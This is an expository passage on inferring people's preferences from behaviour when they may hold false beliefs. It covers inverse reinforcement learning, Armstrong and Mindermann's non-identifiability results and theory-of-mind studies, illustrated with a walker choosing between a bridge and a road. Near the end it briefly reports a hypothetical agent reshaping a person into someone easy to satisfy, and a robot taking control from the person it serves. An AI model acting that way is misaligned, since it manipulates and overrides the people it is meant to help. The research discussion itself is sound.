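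More recent methods relax different assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) doesn't require the learner to know how the agent's observations depend on the state, and checks whether the agent's final action is optimal given its final belief. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reconstructs beliefs with an imperfect world model and bounds how much the imperfections can distort the inferred reward. *MA-UITD* (2026) studies several interacting agents. It first estimates their beliefs from behaviour, then infers their rewards given those beliefs, and leaves joint inference to future work.

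### Why known uncertainty can help

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that the demonstrator's uncertainty can make the learner's task easier, provided that the learner knows the probabilities the demonstrator is using.

The paper studies yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having a heart attack and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. An optimal doctor treats a patient if the probability of a heart attack is at least c. The learner can therefore find c by looking for the probability at which the doctor starts treating patients.

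If every case were clear, every optimal doctor would treat exactly the patients who were having heart attacks. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no amount of data would then determine c. With doubtful cases, the number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, is

log(2/δ)/(p_c·ε)

where p_c is roughly how densely the cases cluster around the doctor's threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 738.

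Suppose a forecast gives the chance that the bridge will be open each evening, and an optimal walker believes it. If she takes the bridge whenever the chance is at least one in three, and the road otherwise, the learner can infer that missing an open bridge is twice as bad for her as walking to a closed one. If the forecast were always 0% or 100%, the learner could infer only that she prefers an open bridge to the road and the road to a closed bridge.

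A soft-optimal walker would reveal more, because she makes mistakes even in clear cases. Laidlaw and Russell doubt that this is a good model of a doctor, who wouldn't randomly refuse to treat patients with obvious heart attacks. They instead allow for mistakes like those of a doctor in a hurry, who might look only at blood pressure and heart rate and choose the best rule based on those. If the learner knows which facts she uses, it can still find c with about as few decisions. If it also has to work out which facts she uses, the number of decisions it needs can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

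That doctor is uncertain rather than mistaken, because her probabilities are correct for the facts she considers. The same reasoning doesn't cover confident error. Suppose a doctor treats anyone she thinks has at least a 20% chance of having a heart attack, but she wrongly halves the risk for patients without insurance. She then treats uninsured patients only if their actual risk is at least 40%. The learner infers c = 0.2 for insured patients and c = 0.4 for uninsured patients, which would mean she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as unnecessary treatment for the first group but only one and a half times as bad for the second. Laidlaw and Russell propose comparing c between such groups as a test of fairness. The test would correctly find that she treats the groups differently, but she does so because of a false belief about risk, not a lack of concern.

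### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator who starts out uncertain changes her behaviour as she learns, but most methods assume her policy is fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what is good for her. One of their examples is a recommendation system for a person who doesn't yet know which films she likes.

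A *no-regret* demonstrator may explore however she likes, as long as the reward she loses per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. A *Boltzmann* demonstrator is soft-optimal given her current estimates of the actions' values, which approach the true values.

A learner can find out which action is best by watching a no-regret demonstrator. When there is only one state, the learner assumes that her latest action is the best one, and over time it loses hardly more than she does. But no method can guarantee that the learner will find out more than which action is best, because she may end up choosing like a perfectly optimal demonstrator.

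The learner can infer more from a Boltzmann demonstrator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it can estimate the rewards from her average choice frequencies since the beginning, provided it knows the sum of all the actions' rewards. Her early mistakes matter less over time. If the errors in her estimates add up to at most √T over T evenings, the average error is at most 0.1 after 100 evenings and 0.01 after 10,000.

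The correct-beliefs assumption then holds for a walker who has learned how often the bridge is open, and the learner can find u. The guarantee doesn't extend to someone whose estimates never approach the truth, such as a walker who is sure the bridge opens on half of all days and blames every closed evening on bad luck.

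## Attributing unexplained behaviour to false beliefs or to unusual preferences

A walker who keeps heading for a bridge that is nearly always closed may believe that it is usually open and put the closures down to bad luck, or she may like the bridge itself. Suppose the bridge is open on 10% of evenings. The *mistaken walker* is sure that it is always open, and she values getting home early at 1. The *bridge lover* knows the true frequency, values going to the bridge at 1 even when it is closed, and doesn't mind when she gets home. Both have log-odds of 1 for choosing the bridge, so both head for it on 73.1% of evenings.

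Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would assume that he underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. But he would have behaved the same way if he had overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

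The second explanation sounds absurd, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that a general preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), a person's *planner* is a function D that turns a reward r into a policy. It includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. The learner knows her policy π and looks for a planner and a reward such that D(r) = π.

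Their first theorem is that any reward can be part of such a pair. The proof uses an *indifferent planner*, which returns π whatever the reward is. If the walker has this planner, her preferences don't affect her behaviour, so her behaviour contains no information about them.

A planner can also work against the person's wishes. For any planner D, let −D be the planner that responds to a reward r as D would respond to −r. Then (−D)(−r) = D(r), so a woman who wants to be early and chooses well behaves exactly like one who wants to be late and reliably chooses badly.

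Armstrong and Mindermann claim that observing her in more environments doesn't solve this problem. They don't prove this as a separate theorem, but the negative planner shows why it is true. If the planner takes the environment as an input as well as the reward, the equation (−D)(−r) = D(r) holds in every environment, so the two women behave identically at any bridge the town could build. Amin and Singh's experimenter could recover the reward from several environments because she assumed the agent was optimal, which fixes the planner.

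An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, either. Whatever policy it follows, there is some reward under which its loss, compared with the best policy, is at least half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. The largest possible loss is the gap between the best and worst policies under the reward that makes this gap widest. The assistant's loss under that reward and its loss under the negative of that reward add up to the gap, so one of the two losses is at least half of it.

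### False beliefs as planners

A false belief can be represented as one kind of planner. For any believed dynamics b, let D_b be the planner that takes a reward r and returns the soft-optimal policy for r under b. The mistaken walker's planner uses a b in which the bridge is always open, and the bridge lover's uses the true dynamics p.

These planners are a small part of the set that Armstrong and Mindermann consider. None of them is indifferent to the reward, because a soft-optimal demonstrator always responds to the immediate reward of an action. But they do include at least a soft version of Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner, because someone who believes that her actions have no effect on what happens next will choose by immediate reward alone. Armstrong and Mindermann pair the greedy planner with the indicator reward, which is 1 for the observed action and 0 for the rest, to reproduce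 the observed behaviour. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the log-policy reward also reproduces it.

False beliefs can even reverse the inferred reward. Suppose a walker wants to be late, with u = −2, and thinks that the road gets her home early half the time and the bridge never does. The road is then worth −1 to her and the bridge 0, so she takes the bridge on 73.1% of evenings. Another walker, with u = 2, would take the bridge equally often if she thought that it got her home early half the time and the road never did.

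Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he has four tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and judge from his manner that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching belief.

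### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program can produce the policy π by applying the planner to the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
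2. Given π, short programs can build several degenerate pairs, such as the indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere, or the greedy planner with the indicator reward.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

Negating both a planner and a reward also takes only a short program. So if a sensible planner-reward pair implies that the walker wants to be early, another pair of similar complexity implies that she wants to be late.

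A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true pair had the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like these have short descriptions.

Their last premise is that any pair we would accept as a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this but call it a conjecture. A sensible pair has to include information that a policy alone doesn't contain, such as how strong each of the person's biases is. They cite a study in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that across cultures, within one culture,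 and sometimes with their own earlier opinions.

The argument about negative rewards is weaker than it first appears. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. If negation adds ten bits, the reversed reward is about a thousand times less probable, even though the two programs are nearly the same length. But which program is shorter depends on the language, and no observation of the walker can correct a bad choice of language. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes the same situation in physics, where two theories that make identical predictions keep their relative probability whatever the data. This has no practical importance in physics, because either theory can be used to make the predictions, but it matters a great deal to an assistant that must decide whether to get the walker home early or late.

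The degenerate pairs are a more serious problem if the conjecture is true. They would then be shorter by the number of bits needed to describe a person's biases, which could be far more than ten.

Penalising only complex rewards doesn't solve the problem, because the indifferent planner with a reward of zero still scores well. Penalising only complex planners fails because the greedy planner with the indicator reward still scores well. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes both pairs, but the learner can still combine them by using one pair in some states and the other in the rest.

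In the walker's case, the unusual preference seems to be the simpler explanation. Once we have described the environment, we need one more number, c = 1, to describe the bridge lover, but two to describe the mistaken walker, one for her belief and one for how much she values being early.

### How people attribute beliefs and desires

One objection is that people infer each other's motives every day and often agree about them. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied how they do it. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look at a parking spot behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. A third truck, which sells Mexican food, isn't on campus. Participants judged that he most wanted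 Mexican food and had falsely believed that the Mexican truck was behind the building.

Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios like this one. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the inferences of a model that treats the student as an approximately rational planner in a POMDP and infers his beliefs and desires together. The model's inferences correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. When the model instead assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. People evidently don't assume that others' beliefs are correct when interpreting their behaviour, and a model that does assume this is worse at predicting even the desires people attribute.

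However, participants could rate only how much the student liked each truck and what he expected to find behind the building. They couldn't report that he enjoyed walking round buildings. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios that didn't fit a rational agent. The experiment therefore shows that people readily attribute false beliefs alongside ordinary desires, but not how they choose between a false belief and an unusual taste as explanations.

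Later work extended the approach to what people say about beliefs. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed participants a player searching boxes for the keys to a locked gem. One group wrote sentences about what the player believed, and another rated how likely the sentences were to be true. A model that infers the player's goals and beliefs together matched the ratings closely, including those for sentences about false beliefs. Fitting the model to the ratings gave minimum probabilities of 75% for "believes", 95% for "certain" and 20% for "might". An earlier study of a similar puzzle, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), found that models that ignored the player's mental states or the role of her plans fitted people's judgments much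 less well.

People also treat repeated behaviour as a sign of preference. In *Theory of mind on demand*, one participant inferred that a friend preferred blonde women from the fact that all his girlfriends had been blonde. By the same reasoning, a neighbour who often saw the walker at the bridge might conclude that the walker liked the bridge.

People can also use evidence other than choices. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) varied whether someone had wanted, expected and caused an outcome, and found that observers could infer what the person wanted from her emotional reaction. We would expect the mistaken walker to look surprised and disappointed at a closed bridge, and the bridge lover, who knows the odds and doesn't mind being late, to look neither.

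### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's preferences and often agree. But they argue that their theorems apply to people as well as machines, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observing behaviour. They call them *normative assumptions* because these concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

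Baker and colleagues' model assumes that the student's rewards come from food, that walking slightly reduces his total reward, and that he chooses sensibly given what he believes. Without these assumptions, his detour could mean that he wanted to avoid lunch.

A second objection is that we could give the learner the assumptions that people use. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and hope that a few minimal assumptions will let the learner infer the rest from data. They deny only that a learner can do without such assumptions, which is a narrower claim than the title of their paper suggests.

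It is less clear whether all the necessary assumptions should be called "normative". The assumption that people usually act on what they have just heard seems like an ordinary fact about psychology, but the evidence for it depends on another assumption about preferences. To test it, a psychologist has to know what her subjects want, so she usually pays them and assumes that they want the money.

People can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may correctly expect others to move efficiently towards food, but then wrongly expect them to be as rational in areas where they plan badly.

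### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tested how well a learner could infer rewards by learning the demonstrator's planner instead of assuming one. They first assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. Since this doesn't exclude the negative planner, they also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that the learner knows her reward in some of the tasks.

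Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The learner can adjust the network to fit known rewards, adjust the rewards to fit a trained network, or adjust both at once. To build in the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal, the learner first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and rewards together.

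The demonstrators were simulated agents in random mazes, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents were short-sighted or gave in to temptation. Others had false beliefs. The *overconfident* agents, for example, overestimated the probability of each move's most likely result. The table gives the true reward that an agent earns by optimising the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

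| How the learner got its planner | All demonstrators | Overconfident | Overconfident with noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal one | 67.0% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| Assumed a noisily optimal one | 79.7% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| Learned it, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Learned it, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

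Learning the planner was better on average than assuming one, but for overconfident agents it was hardly better than the more suitable of the two assumptions. Its advantage was that the learner didn't need to be told in advance how noisy the agent was.

The last row is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because its learner predicted behaviour best, even in new mazes, but inferred almost worthless rewards. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.8% of the overconfident agents' moves, more than any other method. The version that started near optimal predicted 63.7%.

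Using a neural network also reduced the reward the learner earned. When learning from optimal demonstrators, it earned 98.1% of the maximum reward with an exact planning algorithm, compared with about 87% with the learned planners. The exact algorithm earned 97.5% from overconfident demonstrators whose choices weren't noisy, although it didn't model their overconfidence. This is probably because the learner can identify the best square if the demonstrator eventually reaches it, even if her route was a mistake, as Shah and colleagues suggest for a similar result.

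Shah and colleagues concluded that learners would need to compromise between learning biases from data and building in known ones. They tested only simulated agents and warned that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

If the learner knows the person's bias, a mistake can be more informative than a good decision. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which reward she prefers.

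### Taste, error or both

An assistant usually has to act before it knows whether the walker is mistaken. It can presume that her beliefs are true and attribute any unexplained behaviour to her preferences, as in economists' theory of revealed preference. The best argument for this policy is that it respects unusual tastes. She knows her own life better than an observer does, and a learner that explains every surprise as a mistake may never discover that someone wants something different from most people. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the policy an acceptable approximation in many cases, but point out that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean that a person wanted to fail.

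Under this policy, the inferred reward can omit people's real goals. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. After observing six days of delay, a learner that assumes she is optimal apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) likewise finds that overestimating how rational people are can severely damage reward learning.

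The opposite policy is to presume ordinary preferences and attribute any behaviour they don't explain to error. This resembles what philosophers call charity in interpretation. Donald Davidson argued that we can understand a speaker only if we assume that most of her beliefs are true and that her attitudes fit together. Daniel Dennett proposed attributing to an agent the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and the beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and experience. Most people want to get home and few care about bridges, so a false belief may be the more charitable explanation of the walker's route.

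But charity doesn't clearly favour attributing behaviour to error, since both philosophers also tell us to presume that beliefs are mostly true. Dennett's version at least suggests checking whether the walker has had a chance to learn how often the bridge is open. A false belief is plausible if she moved to town yesterday, but a taste for bridges becomes more plausible if she has found the bridge closed on hundreds of evenings.

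An assistant that presumes error risks being paternalistic. If it is sure the bridge lover is mistaken, it will keep steering her away from the one part of the trip she enjoys. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her. That would be even worse if she were rational and the robot had misread her preferences.

A third policy is to keep both explanations and choose an action that does little harm under either. Suppose the walker is on her way to the bridge, and the assistant can see that it is closed. A taxi would certainly get her home early, for a fare worth 0.5 to her. The assistant can also interrupt her, with a disutility of 0.05, to tell her about the bridge and offer the taxi. For simplicity, suppose she believes the assistant and picks the better option.

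| What the assistant does | Value if she is mistaken | Value if she likes bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Lets her walk to the bridge | 0 | 1 |
| Sends the taxi without asking | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tells her and offers the taxi | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Telling her is the best action whenever the probability that she is mistaken is between 10% and 97%. The assistant therefore doesn't need a precise prior, and it never has to decide whether her taste is reasonable.

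This works because the assistant considers only two explanations and telling her has little downside. The calculation also treats one unit of reward as equally important under both explanations. If the assistant gave a small probability to her valuing being early at 10,000, that possibility would dominate the calculation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more disturbing version, in which an agent can change what a person does and gives a small probability to her altered behaviour reflecting what she really wants. The agent may then expect to gain by turning her into someone easy to satisfy.

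### Telling the walker the facts

Telling the walker about the bridge also helps the learner find out which explanation is right. By Bayes' rule, each choice multiplies the learner's odds by the ratio of the choice's probabilities under the two explanations. Until she is told, that ratio is always 1, so the odds stay the same however many evenings the learner observes.

Now suppose someone tells her that the bridge is open on only 10% of evenings. If she was mistaken, her log-odds of taking the bridge fall from 1 to 0.1, and she takes it on 52.5% of evenings. If she likes bridges, she still takes it on 73.1%. Each evening she takes the bridge multiplies the odds that she was mistaken by 0.525/0.731 = 0.72, and each evening she takes the road multiplies them by 0.475/0.269 = 1.77. The table shows the combined effect of 20 informed choices.

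| Evenings on the bridge, out of 20 | What the choices favour |
|---|---|
| 8 | error, by 65 to 1 |
| 10 | error, by 11 to 1 |
| 12 | error, by 1.8 to 1 |
| 13 | liking for bridges, by 1.4 to 1 |
| 15 | liking for bridges, by 8 to 1 |

If the learner began with even odds, 10 evenings on the bridge raise the probability that the walker is mistaken to 92%. If it began 10 to 1 in favour of a liking for bridges, the same evenings leave the two explanations about equally likely. With only 20 evenings, chance can also mislead the learner. A mistaken walker's choices would favour the wrong explanation 19% of the time, and a bridge lover's would do so 14% of the time. With 100 informed evenings, both figures are below 2%.

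The test depends on the walker hearing, believing and using the information. If the mistaken walker ignores it, she still takes the bridge on 73.1% of evenings, just as the bridge lover does. If her belief moves only halfway, to 55%, she takes the bridge on 63.4% of evenings, and at that rate the evidence favours neither explanation, however long the learner watches.

A woman who fully believes the announcement may also take the bridge on 63.4% of evenings. Suppose she was sure before the announcement that the bridge was open, and she values both taking the bridge and being early at 0.5. The announcement lowers her probability that it is open to 0.1, so her log-odds of taking it fall from 1 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, the same as the half-persuaded woman's. The learner could distinguish the two by offering a bonus worth 1 for getting home early. This raises each woman's log-odds by the probability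 she gives to the bridge being open, which is 0.55 for the half-persuaded woman and 0.1 for the other.

Even if the test works perfectly, it shows only whether she was mistaken. A woman who always knew that the bridge was open one evening in ten, and who values being early at 10, would also carry on as before. Unlike the bridge lover, she would be glad of an expensive taxi.

The test also assumes that she pursues what she wants. A woman who wants to be late but reliably acts against that aim would respond to the news exactly as the mistaken walker does. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point about Alice. In practice, we could tell whether she wanted Bob or his money by watching her play when she knew his cards, but only because we already make many normative assumptions about other people.

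They suggest that looking at how Alice makes her decision might help. Suppose she is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%. The first seems to want money and the second seems to want Bob to win. But this inference is sound only if the variable that looks like a chance of winning represents one, and the variables in a human brain aren't labelled.

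Some people keep doing things they don't value even when they know the facts. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available. He may be in denial about the health effects, or he may think that he would start again whatever he did. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in many imagined situations, so even unlimited data of this kind wouldn't lead a standard learner to reject it. Yet most of us would want an assistant not to offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans don't regard this as paternalism, because it doesn't impose anyone else's values on him.

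They mention a proposal to rely on the choices people make after enough reflection, for example after taking their time, consulting experts or trying the options. The walker could spend a week on each route before deciding. This would give a false belief more chances to be discovered than an announcement would, but the learner would still have to decide how much reflection is enough and which influences on her count as help.
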